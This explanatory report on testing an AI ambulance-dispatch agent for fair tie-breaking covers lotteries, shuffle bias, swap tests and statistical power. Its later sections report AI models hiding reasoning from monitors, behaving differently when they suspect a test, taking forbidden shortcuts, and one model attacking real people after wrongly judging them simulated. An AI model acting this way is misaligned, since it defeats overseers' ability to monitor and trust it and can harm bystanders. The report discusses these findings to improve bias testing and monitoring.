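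Their solution adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The department would commit to its program well in advance, and later to the applications. It would take the seed partly from a public ceremony or independent organisations, so that it couldn't control the result. It would then publish a proof that the committed program, applied to the committed applications, produces the announced winners. Outsiders could check this proof without seeing any names. The proof can't easily show that every application came from a real person, so an official could still add invented entries and, if one won, give the place to a friend.

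It also wouldn't have prevented the 2011 error by itself. A faulty program gives the same faulty result every time, and a proof that the department had followed the program would still have been valid. Kroll and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to check that the program does what the law requires. The department could also have compared the winners' application dates with everyone else's before it announced the results. A dispatch service has even more reason to test its draw beforehand, because it can't undo its decision after a caller has died.

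### The draft lottery of 1969

In December 1969, American officials drew capsules containing birthdays to decide the order in which young men would be drafted into the army. They had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them too little. The army called the lowest draft numbers first, and the average number was about 201 for January birthdays and 122 for December ones, so men born in December were at greater risk. If every date had had the same chances, the expected average for each month would have been 183.5. *Accountable Algorithms* gets the direction of the bias wrong, saying that too many of the men selected had birthdays early in the year.

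The officials held the draw in public, and it still went wrong without anyone needing to cheat. People watching the capsules come out couldn't tell whether they had been well mixed when they went in.

Software can mix badly too, commonly by going through a list and swapping each entry with one chosen at random from the whole list. With three callers, this can happen in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely ways, but there are only six possible orders, and 27 doesn't divide evenly by six. The caller who starts second ends up first in 10 of the 27 cases, and the caller who starts third in only 8. The correct method, the Fisher–Yates shuffle, fills each place with a caller chosen at random from those not yet placed. That gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equally likely ways, one for each order.

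## Testing and monitoring the agent

Watching a dispatch agent settle one tie reveals little about whether it is fair. Suppose it sends the ambulance to Ana. A fair coin would choose her 50% of the time and an agent that always favours her would do so 100% of the time, so the result is only twice as likely under bias. If Ana wins ten independent ties in a row, that result is 1,024 times as likely under bias as under a fair coin.

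A single decision can still reveal some faults. If the booking agent chooses Emil over Dina, who asked a week earlier, it has broken its rule. An inspector can replay one draw from its seed and confirm the arithmetic. But the replay takes the survival estimates as given, and only a series of cases can show whether the model that produced them is biased towards some callers.

### Swapping the claimants' places

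Testers start with a tied case and change one thing at a time. The tie matters because position bias is strongest when options are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

In the simplest swap test, testers give the model the same two calls twice, once with Ana's first and once with Ben's first. The estimates should stay at 0.60 and 0.58. If testers also keep the seed fixed, the same person should win both times, because the dispatch code numbers addresses by call time, not by their place in the prompt. Testers should compare the estimates as well as the winners, because an estimate can move by two or three points without changing the winner.

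If the model itself names the winner, testers have only the names to go on, and they can easily misread them. If they list Ana first in half the ties, an agent that always takes the first-listed person gives her half the wins. A count by person then looks perfectly fair, while a count by place shows that the first place won every time. Żatuchin sorts pairs of answers by whether the same option or the same place wins in both orders, which separates four kinds of agent:

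| Agent | Ana's share of wins | First place's share of wins | Same person wins in both orders | Same place wins in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a fresh fair draw each time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always takes the first-listed person | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always takes Ana | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Takes the first-listed in half the cases and the second-listed in the rest | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

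The last agent passes a check of how often it chooses each person and a check of how often it chooses each position, so testers can detect its fault only by comparing its answers to the same pair in both orders. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports similar behaviour in two studies, where reversing the order of two statements changed a model's choice in 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs. The model favoured the second position in one study and had almost no overall preference in the other.

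Testers should also allow for a bias towards later places in the list. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons in which a model's verdict depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever option came second in both orders in 794 of its 908 cases, and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, favouring the second place in 68 of its 142 cases and the first in 38. Testers should shuffle labels separately, because a model might prefer "option 1" wherever it appears. When Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering of their options, models still favoured the early places, so the order mattered more than the number in that experiment.

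A lottery also changes what counts as a good score. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports the *swap error* of eight models, which is how often a model fails to pick the same answer after two answers trade places. It separately estimates how far each model leans towards one of the two versions, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean under both test conditions. A low swap error is good for a judge of answers, but an agent that tosses a fresh fair coin should have a swap error of about 50% and no lean.

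### Swapping names and personal details

The next test swaps Ana's and Ben's names, jobs and ways of speaking but leaves their medical facts, addresses and call times unchanged. A rule-following agent gives each medical file the same estimate under either name. In the dispatch design, the code that compares callers never receives names, so a name can affect the choice only by changing an estimate.

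A small change in a person's file can eliminate their chance of getting help. Suppose the model scores Ben's file at 58 when he speaks fluent English and 55 when he gives the same facts in broken English. The gap to Ana's 60 grows from 2 points to 5, and Ben's chance of getting the ambulance falls from one half to zero. If testers find such a difference between two versions of a file, they can change one detail at a time to find the cause.

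Age needs more care because the rule lets the model use it to estimate survival. A lower estimate for an older caller is a failure only if survival records don't support it.

### Changing who is noticed first and who is nearer

Testers then swap the two call times and change nothing else. With fresh seeds, the earlier caller should win about half the ties. With a fixed seed, the swap should change the winner every time, because it also swaps the callers' numbers in the draw. If the earlier caller wins 70% of draws with fresh seeds, the agent is partly favoring whoever it noticed first, even though no written rule tells it to.

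The booking agent, by contrast, should choose the earlier request every time. Testers should also switch off the dispatch agent's random-number service. The agent should then choose the address whose call reached the switchboard first, even if it recognised the other emergency sooner.

A test with a late caller checks whether the agent updates its random choice correctly. If a third address with an equal claim is added before the ambulance leaves, all three should end up with a 1/3 chance of getting it. If the programmer has mistakenly made the agent toss a fair coin between the current winner and the newcomer, the newcomer gets a 1/2 chance and the other two get 1/4 each.

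To test whether distance affects the agent's choice, testers must keep survival chances fixed. For example, they can move Ana from four minutes away to nine and raise her chance of survival with the crew beside her from 0.68 to 0.78. With a loss of 0.02 per minute, her estimated chance stays at 0.78 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.60. The agent should still draw lots with equal chances. If Ana now wins less often, the agent is using distance to break ties.

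A companion test moves Ana to nine minutes away without improving her condition. Her score should fall by 10 points, which takes her out of the draw. If it falls by 20, the agent is counting the drive twice, and if it doesn't fall at all, the agent is ignoring the drive.

### Moving a gap across the tie margin

In the last test, Ben's score stays at 58 while Ana's rises one point at a time from 58 to 66. Ana should win half the draws at every score up to 62 and all of them from 63 up.

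An agent that always serves the person with the higher score fails when Ana scores 59. The kidney experiments suggest that a model left to itself is likely to fail this way. If Ana's share of wins rises gradually as her score goes from 59 to 66, the model is probably weighing the gap itself instead of letting the code apply the margin. If she wins every time at 62, the programmer has treated a gap of exactly 4 points as outside the margin. Testers should repeat the sequence from other starting scores to catch rounding errors.

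Testers need only a few runs at each score, since a fair draw between Ana and Ben would hardly ever choose Ana ten times in a row. If Cara is added to Ben's address, the agent should send the ambulance there every time.

### How many ties it takes

Testing for a slight bias takes far more ties. Suppose one kind of caller should win half of n independent ties but really wins a share p = ½ + d. If the agent is fair, the observed share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A test at the 5% significance level raises an alarm when that share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half, so a fair agent causes a false alarm 5% of the time. Testers usually also want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm if the bias is real. For that, the true share must lie beyond the alarm line by 0.842 of its own standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)/n):

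d = 1.96 × 0.5/√n + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = [(0.98 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / d]².

For a 60/40 bias, p is 0.6 and d is 0.1, so n = (1.3925/0.1)² ≈ 194. The table also shows how long a service with one tie a day would take to collect the cases.

| True split | Independent ties needed | Time at one tie a day |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 47 | 7 weeks |
| 60/40 | 194 | 6 months |
| 55/45 | 783 | 2 years |
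| 51/49 | about 19,600 | 54 years |

Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many ties. With 194 ties, the test flags a bias if either side wins 111 or more. If neither side does, that is only weak evidence that the agent is unbiased, because a test of this size would detect a 55/45 bias only about 28% of the time.

Testers can run the code for the random draw 19,600 times in moments, so they can check it very precisely. Checking the model's estimates is slower because it requires thousands of different cases.

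### Repeated prompts and false alarms

Asking about Ana and Ben 194 times doesn't produce 194 independent ties. When *JEV versus LLMs* replayed 493 identical requests, the model chose the same winner 98.6% of the time. Repeats like these measure how steadily a model answers one question, but reveal almost nothing about how it treats other callers. If a model's answers to the same case have a correlation of r, then

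effective number of cases = answers ÷ (1 + (repeats per case − 1) × r).

With 20 cases, 50 repeats each and r = 0.9, 1,000 answers are worth about 22 independent ones.

Żatuchin's reanalysis of whether models prefer text they wrote themselves shows how misleading it can be to treat every trial as independent. Doing so produced a result that chance alone would give about once in 10,000 times, while a test that accounted for the grouping of trials by model gave a probability of 14%. For a future study with five models, raising the trials per combination from 200 to 3,000 would increase statistical power from 66% to 85%. Keeping 200 trials and using eight models would give 86%.

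Testers of a dispatch agent should use their test runs to cover different injuries, call lengths, languages and pairs of callers. A few repeats of each case are enough to measure instability. When a test covers only the code's random draw, though, each repeat counts as a new tie because it uses a fresh seed.

Testing many attributes makes a false alarm more likely. If testers run independent checks on 20 attributes at the 5% level and the agent is fair on all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. They can lower the level to 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each attribute, but then they need about 370 ties instead of 194 to find a 60/40 bias. It often takes less testing to keep the 5% level for a first search and then use new cases to retest any attribute that raised an alarm, because a false alarm will seldom recur in the same direction.

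### Watching live ties

Tests before release can't cover every call, and someone may later change the model, the prompt or the margin. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company checks its own models with a similar combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to provoke failures.

The log for each tie should record the draw, any human decision, and each caller's position in the model's prompt. Position is easy to forget, and Żatuchin could study it in only 27 runs of the experiment because the other records left it out. A program can use the seed and commitment to replay every draw overnight and report any that don't match.

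The share of conflicts that end in a draw is another useful check. If competing callers' scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 15 points, about one two-caller conflict in six should fall within the 4-point margin. If only one in 50 does, somebody may have changed the margin, or the model may have started answering in multiples of five. Scores in multiples of five are either equal or at least 5 points apart, so a 4-point margin has no effect. Too many ties could mean that the model gives almost everyone the same score.

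The gaps between estimates can reveal manipulation. Gaps of 5 points should be about as common as gaps of 4. If they are twice as common, an operator or the model may be nudging estimates just far enough to avoid a draw.

The service has to compare each group's wins with the number expected from fair draws to find out which groups keep losing. Each draw among k addresses that includes one of a group's addresses adds 1/k to that group's expected wins. A neighbourhood with one address in each of 60 two-way ties and 30 three-way ties should win about 30 + 10 = 40, and fair draws would give it between 31 and 49 wins about 96% of the time. The service should also count how often each group falls a point or two short of entering a draw, since biased estimates can exclude people before any draw.

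Individual losing streaks are weaker evidence. If 1,000 clinic patients each take part in five separate two-person draws, about 31 will lose all five by chance.

Draws also help the service check its estimates. Chance decides which tied caller gets the ambulance, so the winners are a random sample of those who tied. If the average estimated chance of survival for tied callers from one group was 60% but only 50% of the group's winners survived, the model overrates that group. Finding an error of 10 points takes about 190 winners from the group, and finding one of 2 points takes about 4,700. A small service may never have enough winners to detect such errors.

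### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Reading what the model wrote before each choice seems quicker than counting. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, says that one AI agent typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning text the other uses to plan them. Such a review would catch a model that wrote "Ana has children, so she should go first", but not one that favoured Ana for that reason and wrote only about her pulse.

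There is good evidence that this can happen. In tests by Betley and colleagues, Claude models repeatedly called an estimate honest while revising it towards the figure that would send a donation to a good cause. A Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, the hardest of which would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest that earlier models solved this way would take at most six minutes. An agent needs much less thought to prefer one caller to another, so the preference may leave no trace in the text.

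Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving out a topic when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit things unprompted. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding a bias that the model admits to, but a failed swap test should still count as a failure when the model's explanation shows no bias.

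### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave better in a test than in use. 凤凰网科技, citing AISI's work, reports that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic also reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model voiced such suspicions significantly more than earlier models did.

An agent can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card doesn't estimate how much the choices changed or in which direction, which anyone relying on the audit needs to know.

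It isn't obvious whether an agent will behave better in tests or in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Naming the test's objective changed the results substantially, with the correct objective and an incorrect one moving them in opposite directions.

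A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits this pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. That sentence also hints at the objective. It made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

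None of these studies involved ties between people, so the size of the effect on a dispatch agent is unknown. But the suite described above is easy to recognise, because two callers with nearly identical injuries and swapped names look like a test for bias. A model that detects the test may handle these calls more carefully than real ones.

Testers can make their cases less obviously tests by starting from real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers remove identifying details from real conversations and use them to simulate how a new model would behave after release. OpenAI developed the method and has also applied it to agents that use tools. A dispatch service could do the same with last year's calls and make one swap in each.

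If the agent fails a test because it reasoned that the callers weren't real, testers should still record a failure. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. A dispatch model could also mistake a real emergency for a simulated one.

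The service can also run the swap test on live calls. Whenever two calls compete, the software sends the model a second copy with their order reversed. It acts only on the first set of estimates and compares the two sets afterwards, so the ambulance doesn't have to wait for the second. Both copies contain real calls, so nothing in them shows which one the service will act on. The service can run the test on every conflict, not only on ties, so it collects pairs much faster.
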